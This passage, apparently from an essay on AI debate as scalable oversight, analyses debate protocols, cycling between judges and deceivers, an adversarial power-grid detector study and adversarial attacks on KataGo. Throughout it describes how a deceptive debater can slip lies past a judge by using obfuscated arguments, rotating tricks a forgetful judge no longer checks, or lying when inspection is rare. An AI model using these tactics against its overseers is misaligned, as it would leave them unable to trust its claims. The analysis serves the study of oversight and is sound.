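But the protocol can handle only arguments short enough to write out and check in full. If every claim rests on 99 subclaims, an argument three levels deep has 970,299 claims at the bottom, and one five levels deep has about 9.5 billion. The original debate game was attractive because the debaters could skip nearly all the claims in such a tree. Similarly, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

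### Letting the critic answer with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, first proposed in 2025, that keeps the branching argument but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
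3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their truth or falsehood might go together.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim, until they reach one that a human can judge.

When Alice correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to its size, and Bob loses the same number. Until the last round, his error is the mismatch between his estimate for a claim and his later estimates for its parts. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces those later estimates.

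Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He can then give every subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance at all, without contradicting himself. If Alice picks a subclaim that a human can judge and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. She would have to know where the flaw is to do better, so in this game she gets no advantage from making an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

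A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true argument. Even if all ten subclaims are true, he can say that one of them must be false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. If he repeats the trick at each level, his error three levels down is 0.001, and honest Alice can prove him wrong by only that tiny amount.

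The protocol compensates by raising the stakes each round, which works if the argument is *ρ-stable*. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, however the errors coincide. For example, ρ is 10 when ten subclaims must all be true. If Bob misstates the probability of a ρ-stable argument's conclusion by some amount, he must misstate the probability of at least one subclaim by 1/ρ of that amount. Multiplying the stakes by ρ each round therefore lets honest Alice recover what she lost earlier.

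Only an honest prover needs stability. Bob can still beat a false argument that isn't stable, so the protocol errs by rejecting some true arguments. Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrected this.

The guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response. In every such equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that her arguments are stable and her subclaims answerable on nearly all questions. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three rounds, the guarantee of 95 percent accuracy holds only if each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600. Honest Alice's guaranteed average payoff is only 1/256, and chance can move her score in the last round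 by much more, so a training method would have to detect a very faint signal.

The order in which the players commit also matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's winning strategy by playing him repeatedly against one fixed Alice and adjusting his probabilities. So for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her on average, but the theorem doesn't provide one Bob who beats them all. Similarly, even if every lie is rejected by some judge, there may be no single judge who rejects every lie. In prover-verifier games, the verifier usually commits first.

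### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game. The models argued about multiple-choice questions on long reading passages. Stronger models took the human's place and decided whether the final subclaims were true. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

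Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its errors did not steadily decline. The prover's rewards stayed negative or near zero, and its behavior barely changed from the untrained model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50 percent.

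Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between incentives and optimization, since a game can reward honesty in equilibrium even if ordinary training never reaches it. They consider the problem structural and not a result of using small models, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A prover that hardly changes has neither found nor rejected a dishonest strategy, and the smallest model's prover received about 20 updates in at most 100 rounds of training. The estimator also learned from the stronger models' verdicts on its subclaims instead of from the protocol's payoffs. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they had limited computing power, used shallow debates and did not test obfuscated arguments.

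The general concern is still reasonable, and the theorem's tiny reward for honesty makes it more pressing. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory of scalable oversight should center on learning. Most of that theory has so far been about which problems ideal players could settle.

### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

Li and colleagues have since designed a simpler protocol in which Bob needs neither probability estimates nor training against a particular Alice.

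1. Alice states her answer and splits it into q subclaims, saying which are true and which are false. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, must lead from these to her answer.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the answer is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation.
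4. Alice splits that subclaim in turn. After d rounds a human judges the last one, and Alice loses if the human disagrees with her about it.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob has read none of them, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one she is wrong about. The sensitivity ρ here is the inverse of that chance, or about 4.

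If Alice says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50, so ρ is 50. If the limit is below 50, he can just object that the argument is too fragile.

| What Alice's conclusion rests on | ρ | Chance that a random pick hits a false subclaim | Chance of reaching a false claim after three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | about 4 | at least 1 in 4 | at least 1 in 64 |
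| 50 of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | at least 1 in 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 99 | at least 1 in 99 | at least 1 in 970,299 |

The general definition covers any rule for combining subclaims. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the weights add up to at least 1 in every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion. The smallest possible total weight is the *fractional block sensitivity* ρ, which is the same quantity as the stability in prover-estimator debate. Bob then picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form one of those sets, since correcting them would change the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form such a set,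 so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Over d levels, Bob reaches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters need on the order of ρ^d repetitions to catch a lie, multiplied by a logarithmic factor if they want to be nearly certain of catching it. Exploring the whole tree would take q^d checks. With q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 3, about 293 runs catch a false answer with 99 percent probability, while the full tree contains 970,299 claims.

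But when every subclaim must be true, ρ equals q and the protocol saves nothing. Many mathematical proofs have this form, and so does Alice's argument about RSA-2048. An honest prover then has to find another argument for the same conclusion that tolerates some errors, and there may not be one.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both players, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. If the answer is true and Alice has a robust argument whose subclaims she can answer, she wins every run against any Bob. If the answer is false, Bob catches any Alice at the stated rate by following his sampling recipe. The same recipe works against every deceiver, whereas the prover-estimator theorem provided no such recipe. The new guarantee also applies to each question, while the older one allowed Alice to be wrong on a small share. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to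 reach by training, but they report no experiments.

Like the 2018 theorem, this one assumes a judge who never errs, and repetition makes a real judge's mistakes matter more. If a judge wrongly rejects one true subclaim in a hundred, an honest Alice has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 293 runs without a loss. The judge could tolerate a few losses, but she would then have to distinguish an honest Alice who loses 1 percent of the runs from a liar who may lose only about 1.6 percent.

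### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do substantially better. Suppose every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ. A checker sees the whole tree of claims, has an honest Bob's help, and may ask m questions about how a human would judge individual claims at the bottom. The checker's chance of accepting then differs by at most m/ρ^d between a case where the conclusion is true and some case where it is false. The checker must therefore ask at least (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − ε in both cases.

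The proof uses a set of bottom-level claims that the checker is unlikely to ask about and that would change the conclusion if their answers were reversed. Such a set always exists if ρ^d is large compared with m. The proof then compares the original world with a second one in which only these answers are reversed and Alice argues just as before. Unless the checker asks about one of these claims, it sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

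For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000 and d is 1, so 20 questions give an advantage of at most 2 percent. Checking 20 steps at random already achieves this, so no other way of choosing them would do better. The bound also applies to doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human judgment. Bob must still work out for himself how a human would judge the other steps, and the bound counts those questions too.

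The proof assumes *black-box* access to human judgment. The checker can find out what a human would say about a claim, but it can't use knowledge of how humans reach their verdicts or how a verdict on one claim affects another. In computer science, some of the most powerful methods of checking a proof examine the inner workings of the procedure that gives the verdicts. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with a human, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would allow better protocols.

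Real verdicts follow patterns, so a critic who has seen a thousand misleading arguments about floating icebergs may suspect the right step before checking anything. The bound doesn't apply to such a critic. The black-box assumption leaves out lessons that carry over from old lies to new ones, and the argument for truth depends on those lessons. But Alice's recipe requires subclaims that nobody in the debate can judge better than chance, so once her opponents learn to see through one kind, she has a reason to look for another.

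## Why judge and deceiver can go round in circles

When a trick stops working, the deceiver can return to an old one if the judge has stopped looking for it. This can lead to *cycling*, in which the two repeat the same moves, possibly forever, each countering the other's latest strategy without making lasting progress.

### Two tricks and a judge who can look for one

Suppose a deceiver has two tricks, A and B, and the judge has time to look for only one of them in each argument. She catches the lie if she looks for the trick the deceiver used, and otherwise accepts it. After each argument, whoever lost switches to the choice that would have won.

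| Step | Judge looks for | Deceiver uses | Outcome | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Judge catches the lie | Deceiver switches to B |
| 2 | A | B | Judge accepts the lie | Judge switches to B |
| 3 | B | B | Judge catches the lie | Deceiver switches to A |
| 4 | B | A | Judge accepts the lie | Judge switches to A |

Then they are back at step 1. Over a full loop, the deceiver uses each trick half the time and the judge looks for each half the time. Those averages match the game's only equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal odds. But neither player chooses at random during the loop. At every step the judge looks for only one trick, and a deceiver that knows which one can always fool her.

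Game theorists call this game matching pennies. The average of play can settle at a point while play itself keeps circling that point. Azarafrooz (2020), in *Follow the Neurally-Perturbed Leader for Adversarial Training*, warns that it is misleading to call this convergence.

The difference matters when developers stop training and start using the judge. The latest version lets through every lie of one kind. If the developers keep all the earlier versions and pick one at random for each argument, only half of the lies get through, whichever trick the deceiver prefers. No training method can do better with a judge who can look for only one trick at a time. So even if training reaches the equilibrium, the judge may accept half of the lies.

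### The same loop in small steps

Training shifts a neural network's probabilities a little at a time, rather than making it jump from one trick to the other. It moves them along the gradient, the direction in which the network's payoff rises fastest. Let x be the deceiver's probability of using A minus one half, and let y be the judge's probability of looking for A minus one half. The chance that the judge catches the lie is then ½ + 2xy. Leaving out the constants, the deceiver is trained to lower f(x, y) = xy and the judge is trained to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0.

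If both players update at the same time with step size η, the new values are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding these gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, it grows by only half a percent per step, but after 100 steps the players have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start. Smaller steps slow the drift without reversing it. With η = 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to circle just as far, and the distance grows by about 5 percent.

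*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that even the average of past play moves away from equilibrium in this case. Its version of the game puts no limits on x and y. Real probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and that limit eventually stops the outward drift but not the circling.

### What averaging, optimism and replay can fix

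A small change in timing helps. If the deceiver moves first and the judge responds to its new position, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy never changes. With η = 0.1, the players then circle the equilibrium at a distance that varies by only about 5 percent. They still don't reach it, but Gidel and colleagues prove that their average play converges to it. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a convergence rate of 1/T after T steps for alternating updates if the equilibrium gives every option some probability, as it does with tricks A and B.

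*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the standard result on averaging, which is more general. If each player's options form a bounded convex set, and each player faces a bowl-shaped problem with no misleading local optima, then with suitably small steps the average of T rounds of play is within about 1/√T of equilibrium. Games between deep networks don't meet these conditions, so averaging the weights of a hundred past judges may not produce a sensible judge.

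Optimistic updates also aim to bring current play to equilibrium. Each player takes twice the current gradient and subtracts the previous one, in effect assuming that the latest change in the gradient will continue. A judge who sees the deceiver moving toward trick B starts preparing for where the deceiver will be next. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that in games like xy, with any number of dimensions, current play ends up close to equilibrium, and that smaller steps bring it closer. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proves the stronger result that play converges exponentially fast when the payoff matrix is square and has full rank. Gidel and colleagues get a similar result with *extrapolation*, in which each player takes a trial step and then updates using the gradient at that point.

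| Updates in the game xy, with η = 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps | Average of past play |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 times the start | Moves away |
| Alternating | Within about 5 percent of the start | Converges |
| Optimistic or extrapolated | About 0.6 times the start | Converges |

Optimism depends on an opponent whose next move is easy to predict. When Daskalakis and colleagues trained networks to generate DNA sequences, their optimistic method worked better when both networks updated equally often than when one updated five times as often as the other. But with ordinary gradient steps on a simple example, updating the judging network more often was the most effective of the usual fixes. Its opponent then faced something closer to a fixed problem, which narrowed the cycles but did not eliminate them.

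*Replay* means continuing to train on examples from earlier opponents so that the judge doesn't forget old defenses. Memory alone doesn't stop the circling in the game with two tricks, because a judge who remembers both still has time to look for only one. A large family of methods called follow-the-regularized-leader uses an idealized form of replay, choosing each move in response to everything the opponent has done so far. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras that current play under these methods cycles around the equilibrium. Azarafrooz proves this for one of the methods in continuous time, where a measure of the distance from equilibrium stays constant.

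So replay can end the cycle only if a single judge can hold all the defenses at once, and even then it helps only against tricks the judge has already seen. Irving and colleagues suggest using a pool of opponents from different stages of training, but say this isn't guaranteed to work. It isn't always necessary either, since the first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool and later versions didn't.

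### Forgers and police

The best-known arms race in machine learning is the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. One network, the generator, produces fake images, and another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training rewards the discriminator for being right and the generator for fooling it.

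For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the probability p(x)/(p(x) + g(x)) of being real, where p is how often x occurs among real images and g is how often the generator produces it. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the game's only optimum is where g equals p. The fakes are then perfect, so the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half. They also prove that training reaches this optimum if the discriminator becomes optimal before each small update of the generator. But their proof assumes that the generator can produce any probability distribution and the discriminator can compute any function. Real networks can represent only some of these, and the discriminator isn't trained to its optimum before each update.

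In practice GANs often cycle. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained one on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator was supposed to produce points from all eight clusters, but it produced nearly all of them from one, moved to the next when the discriminator learned to recognize them as fake, and kept cycling through the clusters.

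Their explanation also fits a deceiver. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the most convincing fake. The discriminator then learns to reject that fake and becomes less likely to reject anything else, so the generator switches to a different one. Metz and colleagues fixed this by letting the generator take into account how the discriminator would respond over its next few updates. When it looked ahead ten updates, the generator quickly covered all eight clusters. On a harder dataset with 1,000 kinds of image and a small discriminator, the same foresight raised the average number of kinds it produced from about 31 to 327.

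GANs can settle down because the generator can eventually produce images that are indistinguishable from real ones. The discriminator then has nothing left to catch, and the researchers have the generator they wanted. A debater that has to defend a false claim, such as that 91 (7 × 13) is prime, can't make the claim true by practicing. It can only make its arguments look more like arguments for true claims. A judge who does no better than chance therefore means that oversight has failed in debate, whereas in a GAN it is a sign of success.

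A player allowed to choose its own answer can escape the cycle by telling the truth. This is a reason to let debaters choose their answers in training, as Irving and colleagues intended, instead of assigning one of them the lie. But letting them choose also gives the judge fewer lies to catch over time, which causes a different problem.

### Why a perfect checker still meets lies

Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*. Suppose a judge can check any claim, and checking always exposes a lie. She loses 1 point whenever she checks and 20 points whenever she accepts a lie without checking. If a fraction p of claims are lies, she loses an average of 20p points by trusting a claim, so checking is worthwhile only if p is above 1/20, or 5 percent.

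A judge who minimizes her costs stops checking when lies fall below 5 percent, which makes lying safe. When lies rise above 5 percent, she checks everything, and the deceiver no longer gains from lying. So the players can go round in circles again, and the only equilibrium has exactly 5 percent lies, even though the checks are perfect.

The deceiver's payoffs determine how often the judge checks. Suppose an accepted lie earns the deceiver 3 more than the truth and a caught lie earns it 9 less. It is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when the judge checks 25 percent of claims, and she then accepts lies in 3.75 percent of cases. Raising the penalty to 27 doesn't reduce lying. The judge just checks less, 10 percent of the time, and accepts lies in 4.5 percent of cases. But if each check lowers the judge's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the equilibrium rate of lying falls to 0.5 percent.

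The judge can do much better by committing to a checking rate in advance. Suppose the penalty is the original 9 and she announces that she will check a random 26 percent of claims. Lying now loses money on average, so a player that cares only about reward tells the truth, and the judge's average cost falls from 1 per claim to 0.26. This is close to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the judge moving first. But she has to keep paying for checks that never find a lie.

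A debate judge faces a similar difficulty if she votes for the answer she thinks is more likely to be true. If she knows that training has made the first debater almost always honest, she believes its answer and assumes that anyone who objects is probably lying. When the opponent catches it in a falsehood, she may treat that as a slip that doesn't affect the answer. Her verdict then hardly depends on the arguments, so a lie is rewarded almost as much as the truth and little keeps the debater honest. Distrusting both debaters isn't enough either, because early in training, when both argue badly, she learns little about which answer is right from catching one in a lie.

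A fixed rule can solve this in the same way as the promise to check 26 percent of claims. In the prime-counting game, the judge must let the number in dispute at the end decide the winner, even when she is sure that Alice's total is right.

### Forgetting how to catch a lie

The debaters' skills can also decay when nobody lies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to point out lies because there are none. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at optimal play, though its success in games such as Go gave them hope.

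An experiment on power grids shows how quickly a detector can forget. In *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection*, Aslami, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks on the devices that connect sources such as solar panels to the grid. The attacker tampered with the controls at one of ten locations at a time to destabilize the grid's frequency, and the detector had to identify the location.

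The original detector, trained on artificial attacks that stuck to one location, caught 71.6 percent of them. The researchers then trained an attacker against it. This attacker switched between locations and cut detection to 3.6 percent. Next they trained the detector on that attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved detector, and so on for four rounds. Each detector started from the previous one's weights but trained only against the latest attacker. Finally, they trained one detector with replay, using the original attacks 80 percent of the time and each of the four attackers 5 percent of the time.

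| Percent detected by | Original attacks | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Attacker 4 | Extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 71.6 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 15.7 |
| Detector after round 1 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| Detector after round 2 | 19.0 | 38.6 | 68.6 | 2.4 | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| Detector after round 3 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 72.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
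| Detector after round 4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 83.1 | 1.2 |
| Detector with replay | 75.4 | 98.8 | 100 | 98.8 | 100 | 21.7 |

A single round of training reduced detection of the original attacks from 71.6 to 23.6 percent. After four rounds it was 13.6 percent, about as low as the original detector's score against attackers it had never trained on. Detectors forgot other attacks too. On average, a detector's success against an attacker it had trained on fell by a factor of 1.7 after one further round, 2.3 after two and 3.1 after three.

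Replay fixed the forgetting completely. The detector with replay did slightly better on the original attacks than the detector that had specialized in them. But it caught only 21.7 percent of attacks by an extra attacker that it hadn't trained on, even though this attacker hadn't been trained against it either. The researchers had trained the attacker against the original detector and the four that followed.

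The researchers tested each pairing with a trained attacker on only one random run, with about 83 chances to detect something, so differences of a few points mean little. They attribute the near-perfect scores with replay mainly to a lack of variety in the attacks, because much of the test data resembled what the detector had already seen. The detector's reward also always depended on which location was really under attack, whereas a debate judge often has no ground-truth labels to learn from.

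### Does the deceiver run out of tricks?

Suppose there are 50 kinds of lie, and the judge must be fooled 20 times by each kind before she learns to catch it. If she never forgets and can look for all 50 kinds at once, the deceiver gets at most 1,000 lies past her, whatever order it tries them in. After that, she catches every lie. The argument that the arms race favors the truth assumes a judge like this.

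A judge with a poor memory may never win against the same 50 kinds of lie. If she can remember only the last ten kinds she met, the deceiver can rotate through eleven. Each time it returns to a trick, she has just forgotten it. The deceiver wins every time without inventing anything, and an observer who saw only the latest few rounds might think she was making steady progress. The right remedy for this judge is replay, which means continuing to train her on earlier lies. Researchers kept earlier attacks in training when they put Go programs through nine rounds of attack and defense, and Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on solutions from earlier provers.

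If there are always new kinds of lie to find, remembering old ones isn't enough for the judge, and the race depends on how hard the next kind is to find. Suppose an accepted lie is worth 1,000 units of effort to the deceiver, and finding the first new trick takes 1 unit. If each trick takes twice as much effort to find as the one before, the eleventh takes 1,024 units and is no longer worth looking for. If each still takes 1 unit, the deceiver never has a reason to stop. New tricks would become harder to find if what the judge learned from old lies also helped it catch new ones.

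Developers can distinguish forgetting from a lack of carry-over by testing the current judge against both old and new opponents. If old opponents beat it again, it has forgotten something, and if only new ones do, its lessons haven't carried over. The power-grid detectors had both problems, and replay solved only the forgetting. The attackers from the four rounds chose their targets in much the same way, so a small change was enough to get past each new detector. That is discouraging for carry-over, although four rounds are too few to show whether the attackers would ever have run out of ways to get past the detectors.

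### When the judge stands still

Training can fail even if the judge never changes and never errs. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies debaters who don't know in advance which arguments will persuade a fixed judge. In each of T rounds, the Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer, and the Responder argues against it. Both debaters learn the verdict but never the true answer. A false answer counts as a mistake even if it wins the debate.

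How training scores the Responder matters a great deal. Minimizing the number of debates it could lose in the worst case doesn't favor any strategy, because the Proposer might be right every time. That number is therefore T for every strategy, including always giving in.

The paper shows how badly this can go when a single question is asked T times. The Proposer can use a good argument, which leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the Responder says, or a bad one, which leads her to adopt whichever answer the Responder supports. The Proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when it loses. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the Responder always agrees with it, this Proposer never loses, so it never changes and is wrong every time. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4.

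The solution is to count only the debates that the Responder loses when it could have won. This count is its *regret*. A Responder that minimizes regret will object every time, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

That guarantee is useful only if both regrets are small, and sometimes they can't be. In another example, the judge's verdict on one special question always reveals the right answer. On every other question, the Proposer must guess which of two arguments will hold up, and it may lose half of those debates on average whatever it does. Its worst-case regret is therefore T/2, even if it learns the answer to the special question. A Proposer that ignores past verdicts and guesses at random on the special question does no worse by this measure. If that question comes up every time,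 this Proposer is wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

The paper concludes that cooperating debaters deserve more study. The theorem rules out relying on worst-case regret alone to make opposed debaters learn. But the example doesn't show that opposition prevents learning, because a Proposer that remembered the first verdict would have the same worst-case regret and would also make at most one mistake.

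Even cooperating debaters can make many more mistakes if the judge sometimes errs. In one of the paper's examples, three of the four possible combinations of arguments lead her to the right answer. Debaters who choose their arguments at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. But if a random third of her verdicts are wrong whatever the debaters say, the chance of a correct verdict falls to ⅔ × ¾ = ½, so the verdicts carry no information and the debaters do no better than guessing. If they had instead learned from labels that were wrong a third of the time, their error rate could have approached one third. More generally, if debaters make d mistakes while learning from a reliable judge, k misjudged debates can raise that number to the order of k × d.

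## Nine rounds of attack and defense in Go

Replay stopped the power-grid detector from forgetting old attacks, but the detector still missed most new ones. A larger experiment with the board game Go had a similar result after nine rounds of attack and defense.

The Go program in this experiment resembles a judge only in that it has to evaluate positions correctly while an opponent looks for positions it gets wrong. It doesn't judge claims, and it has no honest critic to point out its mistakes. The results therefore bear on just one of the five conditions, whether lessons from old attacks carry over to new ones.

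### A test that favors the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules determine the winner, so a program that learns by playing always has ground-truth labels. The attacker can only make legal moves, whereas a deceiver who writes text can say anything.

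The defender is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then plays out possible continuations. Search per move is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

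The best human still needs a head start against KataGo. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Even that win surprised commentators, because KataGo had easily won earlier games against professionals with the same handicap.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

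In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the *adversary*, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary exploited the way games end. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The adversary steered KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points, then passed too. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers fixed this by barring KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. When they trained another adversary against the repaired program, it found a different trick.

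This adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then slowly surrounds. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it misjudges the danger until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72 percent when it used 10 million. Yet the adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts have also learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

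Irving and colleagues drew hope from the success of self-play in Go, but this result weakens that hope. A player at equilibrium would lose no more than half its games to any opponent if it played both colors equally often. KataGo beat every ordinary opponent but was evidently far from equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

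KataGo's developer, David Wu, offers a more specific explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is usually safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. A rule of thumb is to judge whether an eye is real by counting how many of its corners the opponent holds, but this can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in training games, so the network misjudges them by extrapolating from ordinary groups. Wu says loops can fool people at first too, but that people usually understand them quickly once someone explains the idea.

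### Training on known attacks

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat it in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games even without search.

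It did not work for long against adversaries that kept training. Each row below pairs a newer version of KataGo with the ring adversary trained further to beat it.

| KataGo version | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before training on rings | 97% | not given |
| May 2023 | 47% | not given |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% |

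Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 version that didn't use rings. The adversary led KataGo to give away two stones when a ban on repeating positions prevented KataGo from capturing back. The adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

Wu added positions from both attacks on the December version to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the two-stone adversary then won none of 200 games, and the ring adversary's success rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. But Tseng and colleagues produced the adversary in the last row with only 293 GPU-days of extra training, compared with about 41,500 for that version of KataGo. A GPU-day here is one day of work by one V100 graphics processor.

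### The nine rounds

Wu's training used a small number of positions, mostly chosen by hand. Tseng and colleagues wanted to see whether a defender would do better if it played directly against one attacker after another. They began with the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring adversary, and alternated two steps:

1. They trained the defender, with 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The games against itself were there to preserve its general strength. They stopped when its results against the adversary leveled off.
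2. They froze the defender and trained the adversary against it, starting with very little search for the defender in most rounds and increasing the search as the adversary improved. They stopped when the adversary won most games at some level of search or had used up its budget.

| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
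|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning more than 95 percent of games with 256 visits. But the ninth adversary won 59 percent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536, which was far more search than the adversary had trained against.

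Tseng and colleagues then tested the final defender against an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. They started its training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings. It still found a ring attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. In these games, the defender protects a link between two parts of its ring when it should capture one of the many stones the adversary has left exposed, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

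The training also made the defender somewhat weaker in general. It lost 66 percent of its games against the original, undefended KataGo when each used 4,096 visits.

### One trick to a person, many to the network

These losses happened because what the defenders learned didn't carry over to new adversaries, not because they forgot earlier ones. Given at least 16 visits, each defender typically beat every earlier adversary as well as the latest one. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to a training window large enough to hold the games from all previous rounds, which unintentionally worked as replay.

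This failure is striking because the attacks changed so little. All nine adversaries captured rings of stones. The group inside the ring was very large in round 2 and small in rounds 4 to 6. In rounds 7 and 8 it included positions where the players can take turns recapturing a single stone, and in round 9 it was a small diamond. According to Tseng and colleagues, a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, by capturing the inner group in time.

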